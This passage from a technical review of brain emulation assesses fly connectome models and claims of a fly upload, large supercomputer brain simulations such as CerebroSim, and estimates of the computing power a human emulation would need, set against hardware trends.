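The missing part matters because a fly's legs take their detailed instructions from the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* estimates that about 15,000 neurons are missing there. In Eon's fly, the brain model signals something like "forward" or "left", and a ready-made controller moves the legs. Preserving Hope argues that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such a controller can hide the brain model's errors by turning even badly timed signals into a convincing step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation,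 wants developers to show that activity inside the model matches that in a living fly.

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual-system model, who says that any random network joined to the body like this might generate a walking fly. According to the article, Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation. The objection applies to both methods because the ability to walk comes from training in either case.

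Training a connectome can still test whether its wiring suits a body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a trained controller and reports lower errors and faster learning. But because training set the connection strengths, the result is only weak evidence of how a fly's brain controls its legs.

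Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. Andregg replied that uploading has levels. Preserving Hope answers that, on this view, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Kenneth Hayworth, who in 2011 relayed the advice against early worm simulations, also advises Eon. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

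### A brain and nerve cord without training

Newer maps fill the largest gap in Eon's fly by including the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps both in a single female fly, and a second connectome covers a male. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the female map, told The Transmitter that the earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat".

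In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female's wiring with the 2024 model's parameters unchanged. The network has 172,433 units, a few thousand of which are probably not neurons. The team first tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and wrote down the criteria for success before each test. As a control, they randomly rewired the network while keeping each neuron's sign and number of connections.

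Seven of the 15 pathways passed. In general, a pathway worked when it supplied at least 2 percent of the target neuron's input synapses. Some of the failures have known causes. The giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, did not activate its motor neuron because gap junctions carry much of that signal in real flies, and the connectome does not show them. The pathway worked when the researchers added a connection by hand. Stimulating a steering neuron called DNa02 increased activity in the legs on its own side, which would turn the fly the wrong way. In a real fly, DNa02 shortens the strides on that side, but the simulated network has no ongoing activity for it to reduce. Eon's fly also steers with DNa02, but its hand-built link to the body hides this error.

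Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a virtual body. Their fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources placed behind walls, while the rewired one reached 18 percent and a random walk about 7 percent. They conclude that navigation needs the measured wiring, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that this wiring supplies a strong "approach" signal that random wiring lacks. The network does not compute the route. A hand-written rule works out the turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network contributes a number that scales the turn toward or away from the smell. The neurons that supply this number fired about 154 times per step in every intact run. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the brain region these neurons belong to, and substituted a constant, the fly still reached every source in the arena they used for that test.

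In the same experiment, the model's internal activity was far from a fly's even though its behaviour looked right. In a living fly, a given smell activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. In the model it activated 68 percent, and two different smells activated nearly the same cells. Once started, the activity continued without any smell. Weakening the output of one class of neurons to 15 percent of its original strength brought the response close to the natural range.

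This model can also learn, which no worm model in the earlier comparison does. Minnick and colleagues let certain synapses weaken when a smell coincided with a punishment signal, following a mechanism found in real flies. After training, none of 20 simulated flies approached the smell. But in the unadjusted network, punishment alone had the same effect, so the flies had not learned an association. They learned one only after the researchers weakened the overactive neurons. The punishment signal came from outside the network. Kaufman's experiment would also require comparing the trained model with an individual fly given the same training, which no one did.

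### The zebrafish and the cubic millimetre of mouse

Researchers can use calcium imaging to record activity across nearly the whole brain of a living larval zebrafish. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 laboratories had imaged several whole larval brains at synaptic resolution and software had finished tracing the neurons, but people were still proofreading the results. Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact number of synapses. A fish version of Shiu's model needs that proofreading first, because one wrongly joined branch can give a neuron thousands of false connections. Researchers could then test the model against recordings of almost the entire brain, which they can't yet do for the fly.

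In the mouse, the largest such map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain by volume. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proofreading as a particular bottleneck for mammals because mammalian neurons are large and complicated. Many of the connections come from cells outside the block, so even with a perfect map, a modeller would have to guess much of the input.

Models of mouse cortex therefore use such data differently. Wang and colleagues describe two, with roughly 75,000 and 52,000 neurons. The second, from the Allen Institute, has hundreds of distinct neuron models in 17 classes, far more variety than Shiu's model. But its connections are sampled from the connection probabilities between classes, so no model neuron has the wiring of a specific neuron in a real mouse. The model represents a typical piece of cortex and includes nothing that an individual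 mouse had learned.

### Whether the fly weakens the lesson of the worm

The fly results seem to contradict those from the worm. Most predictions of Shiu's crude model were correct, while the worm simulation by Randi and colleagues, which made similar assumptions, fitted their measurements poorly.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Randi's team compared the sizes of responses in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. Shiu's team mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two short circuits that run from sense organs toward muscles, under strong stimulation. In the worm, too, larger predicted responses tended to go with larger measured ones, so a yes-or-no test of a well-studied worm reflex might also have gone well. A fair comparison would need a fly version of Randi's atlas, made by activating single neurons throughout the brain.

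A crude model might also do better in the fly than in the worm for biological reasons. The spiking unit suits more of the fly's neurons, and Shiu and colleagues found that silencing any one cell mattered less as the sugar signal grew stronger, which suggests the circuit has spare capacity. A model of such a circuit can be wrong about one cell and still give the right answer. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that activity in the fly's brain is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, which would keep errors in one circuit from spreading to others. But it also cites an analysis that found similar sparse circuits in the worm, so such grouping can't be the whole explanation.

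The fly results weaken the pessimistic view drawn from the worm, that a wiring diagram is of little use until someone has measured every cell. The fly's wiring diagram, combined with predicted transmitters and one fitted number, was enough to find the neurons behind a reflex and to predict some effects that nobody had seen. Emulation requires much more, and the fly models fail at it for reasons familiar from the worm: unmapped gap junctions, neuropeptides, unknown background activity, and connections wrongly labelled as excitatory or inhibitory. For example, the APL neuron inhibits the Kenyon cells in real flies but excites them in Minnick's model, because the software misidentified its transmitter. Correcting that error helped, but the model's response to smells remained far too strong.

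## Supercomputer runs with as many neurons as a human brain

The largest fly model described so far has about 172,000 units, and a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. Networks with as many model neurons as a human brain have existed since 2005. The most recent, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses, so the synapse count is now also within the usual estimates for a human brain. Nobody has mapped the individual connections of a human brain, so the wiring in these networks had to come from other sources.

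### Fifty days for one second

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich of the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego finished running a network of 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his account, which describes a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square, connected to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, about 4.3 million times as long as the activity itself would last.

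*large brain simulations* (Gruber, 2013) reproduces the institute's description of the run as a benchmark of the resources that a model of this size needs. The network was a simplified version of a more detailed model based on the visual cortex of cats. It had no plasticity, meaning its synapses never changed in strength.

Twenty-seven computers of that period could not have stored 10^15 synapses, which would have taken 37 terabytes per processor even at one byte each. The program must have recalculated the connections each time it used them, as CerebroSim can also do.

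Izhikevich asked on his website why he had run the simulation, since he had always been more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a model with a million neurons, 100,000 times fewer than in that simulation. The model combined cortical circuits from cats with long-range connections from diffusion imaging of a human brain. Diffusion imaging is a form of MRI that tracks the movement of water. Water flows more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the images reveal the large bundles of fibres that link distant regions.

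He also expected the human-sized model to run in real time. *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, a TCU 360 report on one of his lectures, gives his target as 2016, using just under a million processors. He would have needed about 117 million of the processors available in 2005, so he was counting on each becoming more than 100 times faster. The human-sized run of 2024 was still at least 65 times slower than real time.

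### The cat-brain dispute

In November 2009, a team led by Dharmendra Modha of IBM claimed to have run a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* described the simulation as "near real-time", with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses that could learn.

The team's technical paper (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two runs, and "near real-time" overstates the speed of both. The first had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, connected in a pattern measured in the visual cortex of cats. It ran 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate. The slowdown depends on the firing rate because each spike has to reach thousands of synapses. At the 19 spikes per second that a later survey lists for this run, it would be about 12,000 times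 slower than real time. The second run had 0.9 billion neurons, probabilistic connections and a time step ten times longer, and it ran 83 times slower than real time per hertz.

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the announcement a scam and the network "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, prints the letter. Markram's own project also used an IBM Blue Gene computer, but it simulated one small column of rat cortex and gave every cell realistic ion channels. Modha's team used much simpler point neurons.

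IBM's network had about as many neurons and synapses as people then thought a cat's cortex had. But its circuit pattern came from one part of the cortex, and the run didn't test whether the whole network did anything that a cat's brain does. Markram was a competitor, and the tone of his letter shows it, but he was right that calling the network a simulated cat brain misled the public.

Press reports also overstated how much of the human brain had been simulated. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) gives that percentage for about a billion neurons, which is 1.2 percent of the brain's 86 billion. The 4.5 percent figure is roughly right for the cerebral cortex alone.

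### Back to the human count

Other groups soon ran larger networks, mainly to test their software. In 2012 an IBM team simulated 65 billion neurons, each with only about 250 synapses, to develop programs for TrueNorth, a planned brain-inspired chip. In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer using the program NEST. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. According to Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation*, the aim was to find the limits of the software and the machine.

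The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, and they typically have few inputs, so simulating it was an easier way to reach a human-sized neuron count. In 2020 Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a human-scale cerebellum on all 82,944 nodes (connected computers) of the K supercomputer. Their network had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. IBM's "cat" network had more synapses in total. The cerebellum simulation ran about 600 times slower than real time, although a survey table by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, gives 416 times.

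In a 2024 journal article, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). They divided a brain scan into three-millimetre cubes (voxels) and used the scan to set the number of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in each. They used diffusion imaging to estimate the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels, then drew the individual connections at random. Cortical neurons received 1,000 inputs on average, several times fewer than most real cortical neurons receive. Memory was the limiting factor, because the GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, less than five bytes per synapse.

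The commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) estimates that the run includes roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, assuming a high total of 10^15. With the more common range of 1 to 1.7 × 10^14, the share is 28 to 48 percent.

The simulation took 65 seconds per second of brain activity when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. Lu and colleagues label these firing rates alpha and gamma rhythms, but a rhythm requires many neurons to become more and less active together, and neurons can average 7 or 30 spikes per second without doing so. The team also set the rates themselves by adjusting synapse strengths.

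Even at the faster speed, simulating one day would take more than two months. Wang and Aimone point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so research on them would ideally use simulations that run much faster than real time.

#### The picture-rating experiment

Lu and colleagues also tried to make the network behave like the brain of a person who had rated 18 pleasant pictures in a scanner. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. The network had more than 10 trillion synaptic strengths, far too many to fit one by one, so the team assumed that the strengths for neurons of the same type in the same area follow a shared distribution. They adjusted those distributions until the simulated fMRI signal followed the recorded one. They fitted a version with 0.2 billion neurons and then sampled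 strengths for the full network.

To run the task, they injected currents estimated from the person's recording into three pairs of brain regions, including the primary visual cortex. The simulated signals correlated with the recorded ones at 0.75 on average across the cortex. The team also trained a regression to predict the ratings from the real brain's activity and applied it to the simulated activity. The predictions from the simulated activity correlated with the person's actual ratings at 0.655.

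The researchers discarded two trials, leaving only 16 ratings, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.87. The larger problem is that the network's input came from the brain activity of someone looking at the pictures, rather than from the pictures themselves, and the model was fitted to the same person's recording. Information about the ratings could therefore have entered the model through these data. The experiment shows that a very large network can follow a coarse recording, but the network did not evaluate the pictures itself. Wang and Aimone consider the work an important computational milestone, but say that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

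### Fewer neurons in more detail

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. It has only about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments. The neurons are of the "perisomatic" type, according to *Publication* on the website of the simulator, Neulite. In this model, the active ion channels sit around the cell body and the branches conduct passively.

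The Allen Institute, which took part in the project, says that the team used the institute's databases of cell types and connections and that the model covers 86 regions. The connection data show how strongly regions project to one another, but not which cell contacts which.

Simulating one second of activity in the mouse model took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He believed a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But he said that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The mouse model has no plasticity, no detailed sensory input and no neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Arkhipov said much better models would need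 far more data than anyone has.

Another team shortened the time it takes to build a network before the simulation can start, which matters because researchers may have to rebuild a model many times as they adjust it. The usual method prepares the connections on an ordinary processor and copies them to the GPUs. In the method described in Future Timeline's *Human brain-scale simulations move a step closer* (2026), each GPU creates its own part of the network in its own memory, which cut the preparation from nearly 12 minutes to 55 seconds. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) belongs to the same line of work.

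The team used 32 GPUs to test the method on a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. The 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses mentioned in the article, enough for a human cortex, are a projection for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. That network would have more than 4,000 times as many synapses as the one the team ran.

The table lists the main runs. "Statistics" in the wiring column means the modellers knew how common connections were between types of cell or between regions, and generated the individual connections from those frequencies.

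| Year and run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, Izhikevich | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | simplified spiking neurons | statistics from cat cortex | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| 2009, IBM "cat" | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | point | statistics from cat visual cortex | Blue Gene, 147,456 processors | 643 per hertz of firing |
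| 2012, IBM TrueNorth software | 65 billion | 16 trillion | point | loosely based on the macaque brain | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| 2013, NEST | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | random | K computer, 82,944 processors | about 2,400 |
| 2020, cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | point | statistics from cerebellar anatomy | K computer, 82,944 nodes | about 600 |
| 2024, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | random, from human diffusion imaging | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
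| 2025, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | multicompartment | statistics from mouse data | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| 2026, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | random, from human diffusion imaging | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not stated |

The slowdowns don't follow a clear trend. The runs differ in firing rate and time step, and the pattern of connections also affects speed. When Lu and colleagues connected each voxel to only two neighbours, the simulation ran considerably faster than with brain-like connections, because fewer spikes had to travel between distant processors.

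### CerebroSim

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, ran CerebroSim on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They distributed the neurons in proportion to the volume of grey matter in an MRI scan. They placed about 16 billion in 18,432 voxels of cortex and the other 70 billion in 1,536 voxels elsewhere, mainly in the cerebellum.

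Diffusion imaging supplied a table W, in which W_ij is the strength of the link between voxels i and j. The program divides each entry by the total of its row:

P_ij = W_ij / Σ_k W_ik

P_ij is then the probability that a connection leaving voxel i ends in voxel j. If a voxel had links of strength 6, 3 and 1 to three others, about 60 percent of its outgoing connections would end in the first. The connections join randomly chosen neurons. Diffusion imaging cannot show which neurons are actually connected, because it detects bundles containing huge numbers of fibres. It also cannot show in which direction a fibre carries signals.

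Within each voxel, leaky integrate-and-fire neurons form a standard small circuit, and random pulses represent background activity. The program draws synaptic strengths and delays from normal distributions. The strengths never change, because Feng and colleagues found too little biological evidence to set the parameters of plasticity for a whole brain.

#### Speed and scaling

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFlop/s, or 2.4 × 10^16 floating-point operations per second. That was about 1.1 percent of the 18,432 nodes' combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18, based on 120.6 TFlop/s per node.

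Most of the work in such a program is moving data. When a spike arrives, the processor fetches values from scattered places in memory and does very little arithmetic with them. Communication between nodes is also inefficient, because the average spike message is 357 bytes and the network approaches full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages that travel in the same direction. They also use the model's biological delays. A spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send many spikes before they are needed, while the processors are still calculating. With these changes, the whole program ran 59 to 262 percent faster than it did with standard communication methods.

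In 2009 Berkeley Lab predicted that simulating a human cortex in real time would take more than 10^18 operations per second. LineShine's peak speed exceeds that, but peak speed is a poor guide to the performance of a program that uses only a hundredth of it.

In one test, Feng and colleagues enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, and the program kept 91 percent of its efficiency, or 77 percent including start-up and shutdown. In another, they kept the whole-brain network fixed and increased the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, and the program ran almost four times as fast. The main computation in the first test took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity this covered, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

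Feng and colleagues report much more limited biological results. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, about one neuron in 15 million. Excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters in the "epilepsy" condition and steadily in the "normal" condition. Both conditions are versions of the model, and no patient's recording confirms either. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals.

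#### Synapses from a random seed

A computer's random numbers are usually pseudo-random, meaning that a fixed procedure generates them from a starting number called a seed. The sequence looks random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. CerebroSim can use this to avoid storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other values, then uses it to generate the neuron's targets and the strength and delay of each connection. It delivers the spike, discards the list, and regenerates the same list the next time the neuron fires.

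Feng and colleagues tested the memory savings on 144 nodes with 0.78 percent of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8 percent. They credit earlier researchers with regenerating synapses on GPUs.

Regenerating connections from a seed works only because they were random to begin with. A program could use regularities in a measured connectome to compress it, but no short procedure will reproduce exactly which cells are connected, so the computer has to store that information. Learning also requires storage, because once experience has changed a synapse's strength, the original seed gives the wrong value.

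LineShine could probably store a human connectome, at least for a model with point neurons, though nobody has measured one yet. Its 18,432 nodes have about 10.6 petabytes of memory, or roughly 100 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. Storing a synapse's target, strength and delay takes perhaps 10 to 20 bytes.

### Random and measured wiring

The scans behind CerebroSim contain very little information compared with the network built from them. The table of links between the 19,968 voxels has at most 400 million entries, many of them zero. The program generates 100 trillion synapses from this table, an average of about 250,000 per entry.

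With a different seed, the same scans would produce a network with the same statistics but almost entirely different connections. A cortical voxel holds about 870,000 neurons, and a neuron in CerebroSim averages about 1,200 outgoing synapses. Even if all those synapses ended in one voxel, the chance that a given connection would reappear under a new seed is roughly 0.1%.

Randomly connected networks are acceptable for some questions. How strongly inhibition must act to keep activity from spreading everywhere, or whether a network with realistic delays develops a rhythm, may depend mostly on averages. If ten networks built from different random seeds give the same result, the details of the connections probably don't matter for that question. Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre, who co-authored the work on faster network construction, told Future Timeline that a large model would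 let researchers check whether ideas they had tested separately are consistent with each other. A random network can serve that purpose, and engineers can also use it to find where a machine runs short of memory or bandwidth.

Shiu's fly model could predict which cells take part in feeding because its connections came from a real fly rather than from averages. Shuffling the weights of those connections broke the feeding response. CerebroSim has about 675,000 times as many neurons, but it could not make this kind of prediction about any person because none of its neurons corresponds to a particular cell in that person's brain.

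A memory depends at least partly on which synapses have changed and by how much. The brain scans used for these networks don't record that, and a random draw can't recover it. Two people with the same grey matter volumes and the same large fibre bundles would get the same model, whatever each had learned. CerebroSim also can't form memories of its own because its synapses are fixed, and it can't behave without senses or a body.

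CerebroSim meets three of the survey's conditions for a minimal brain emulation: it has enough neurons, uses an acceptable model neuron and runs at the timescale of spikes. It fails two others because it lacks an accurate connectome and its nearly uniform neurons do not represent the brain's diversity of cell types. More nodes would let its makers add synapses or run it faster, but would not correct either failure.

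## How much computing a human emulation needs, and what hardware trends supply

Suppose neuroscientists had the measurements that CerebroSim lacks, including one person's connectome and the properties of every cell type. A computer running the resulting model would have two kinds of work, updating the neurons and updating the synapses:

C = N·a + S·r·b

C is the computing speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), needed to run the model in real time. N is the number of neurons, and a is the number of operations each one needs per second. S is the number of synapses, r is how many times per second the program updates each one, and b is the number of operations per update. For a human, N is about 86 billion and S is 1 to 1.7 × 10^14. The values of a, r and b depend on the model's level of detail and on how the program works.

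### Working the formula

Zanichelli and colleagues give published figures for the number of operations the standard model neurons need per millisecond of simulated time. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs from a few hundred to well over 1,000, because the program has to track at least four variables and calculate several exponentials. The table uses 1,000 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and, by assumption, for each compartment of a larger neuron.

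| Model neuron | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,000 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Five compartments | 5,000 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 300 compartments | 300,000 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 10,000 compartments | 10 million | 9 × 10^20 |

Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the computing in a neuron's branches. Zanichelli and colleagues add that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

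The amount of computing the synapses need depends mainly on how often each one is updated. A clock-driven program updates every synapse at every time step, typically 10,000 times per simulated second. If each update takes ten operations, an assumed round number, simulating 10^14 synapses in real time needs 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At seven spikes per second, the lower of the two average rates in the human-sized run by Lu and colleagues, the same synapses need 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1,400 times less.

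A human-sized network of integrate-and-fire neurons with event-driven synapses needs up to about 10^16 FLOP/s, most of it for the synapses. Using five-compartment neurons instead raises the total to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the neurons.

Real programs need much more capacity than this arithmetic suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene. The simulation occupied 11.5 trillion FLOP/s of the machine's capacity and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, which works out to about 6 million operations of capacity per synapse for each simulated second. At the same rate, a human brain would need about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 60 times the formula's estimate for clock-driven synapses and over 1,000 times its estimate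 for event-driven ones.

The formula covers only running a finished model. Fitting the model to recordings takes many runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little published data to estimate how much computing this would take. Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulated body needs around 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment for all the senses needs several times that.

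### The 2008 table and its dates

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the memory and speed a human emulation would need at different levels of detail. They then extended hardware trends to estimate the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough memory or speed for each level. For speed, they gave two dates, one based on supercomputers and one on commodity computers.

| Level of detail | Memory (bytes) | Year for memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Year, supercomputers | Year, ordinary computers |
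|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 5 × 10^13 | 2008 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 8 × 10^15 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology (compartments) | 10^16 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolites | 10^18 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10^19 | 2034 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 2038 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
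| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 2043 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10^26 | 2069 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, reports that experts at the workshop behind the roadmap considered the spiking, electrophysiology and metabolite levels the most plausible. Estimates for these three levels still range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

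The electrophysiology row is more than 20,000 times the five-compartment estimate above, mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Another factor of ten arises because they counted 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 steps per second, while the published figure of about 1,000 operations covers a whole millisecond, or ten steps.

Some of the roadmap's figures don't follow from its assumptions. For spiking neurons, 10^15 connections, each needing ten operations per step at 1,000 steps per second, require 10^19 operations per second, not the stated 10^18. The supercomputer dates also fit a budget of $100 million better than the stated $1 million, because they match the trend from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that cost about $100 million and reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. A $1 million budget would move the 2019 date to about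 2026.

The roadmap makes a larger error in its memory estimate. It gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits for a model with 10^15 compartments at 14 bytes each, but the correct product is 1.12 × 10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect figure as the top of the range for storage.

Four of the table's dates for unfinished goals have now passed, including both 2019 memory dates. The supercomputer date for spiking neurons was three years too early. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine on the official ranking to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022. Machines of its class cost around $600 million. The memory dates were much too optimistic. El Capitan, the fastest machine of late 2024, has about 5.4 × 10^15 bytes of high-bandwidth memory, less than Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy in 2019. The 2023 date for ordinary computers was fairly accurate, since a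 single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

None of these machines has run a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates only for the hardware, and they listed scanning and interpreting the scans as separate problems.

### Matching what a brain can do

Joseph Carlsmith's *How much computational power does it take to match the human brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives a much lower figure than most of those in the roadmap. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. The roadmap's figures are for emulating the brain, which is a different task.

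Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The software may use any method that works, including a simulation in the strict sense. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with very few operations, but an emulation of a person doing the same calculation would have to update all of that person's neurons and synapses.

Other low estimates have the same limitation. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how many instructions a computer needs to do the retina's image processing, then scaled the result up to 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Eric Drexler, quoted by AI Impacts, compared narrow AI tasks with narrow neural tasks and concluded that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". If either is right, AI may need little computing to match people. An emulation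 could still need a million times more, because its makers can leave out a biological detail only after showing that it does not affect how the brain works.

### How fast computing has grown

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve dense systems of equations. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that performance on the list had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years, or doubling every 13 months. If the top machine had kept to that rate after Roadrunner, it would have reached about 75 × 10^18 FLOP/s by June 2026. LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim, actually reached 2.198 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Top performance therefore doubled about every 20 months between Roadrunner and LineShine, and the most recent doubling, from Frontier's first result in 2022, took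 four years.

The whole list has slowed even more. Its combined performance rose 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026. At that rate, it would double in eight years. But one half-year is a poor guide to the trend, and this one was unusual because only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993 (TOP500, 2026).

ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisation's explanation that AI companies are buying so much memory and other hardware that supercomputing centres struggle to get any. If so, the slowdown is due more to who is buying the chips than to how fast the chips are improving.

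The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every nine months. ITPro also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks 96 large AI data centres. In November 2026 these had the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100 chips. The two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, accounted for 2.1 million of that total.

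At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, those two sites have a combined peak of roughly 2 × 10^21 operations per second, and all 96 sites together reach 1.6 × 10^22. The 96-site total exceeds the roadmap's requirement for electrophysiology, but it is spread over many separate sites and counts operations on 16-bit numbers. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, so its results are not directly comparable with the figures for AI machines.

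Low precision can cause errors in a neural model. Near a typical resting voltage of −65 millivolts, the usual 16-bit format can represent only values about 0.06 millivolts apart. If the voltage changes by less than half of that in one time step, rounding erases the change, so small inputs never add up. Programmers can reduce the problem by storing the difference from the resting voltage, or by using more precise numbers for some quantities. Lower precision would help less on LineShine than on most leading machines, because its processors run only 3.6 times faster with it in a mixed-precision test.

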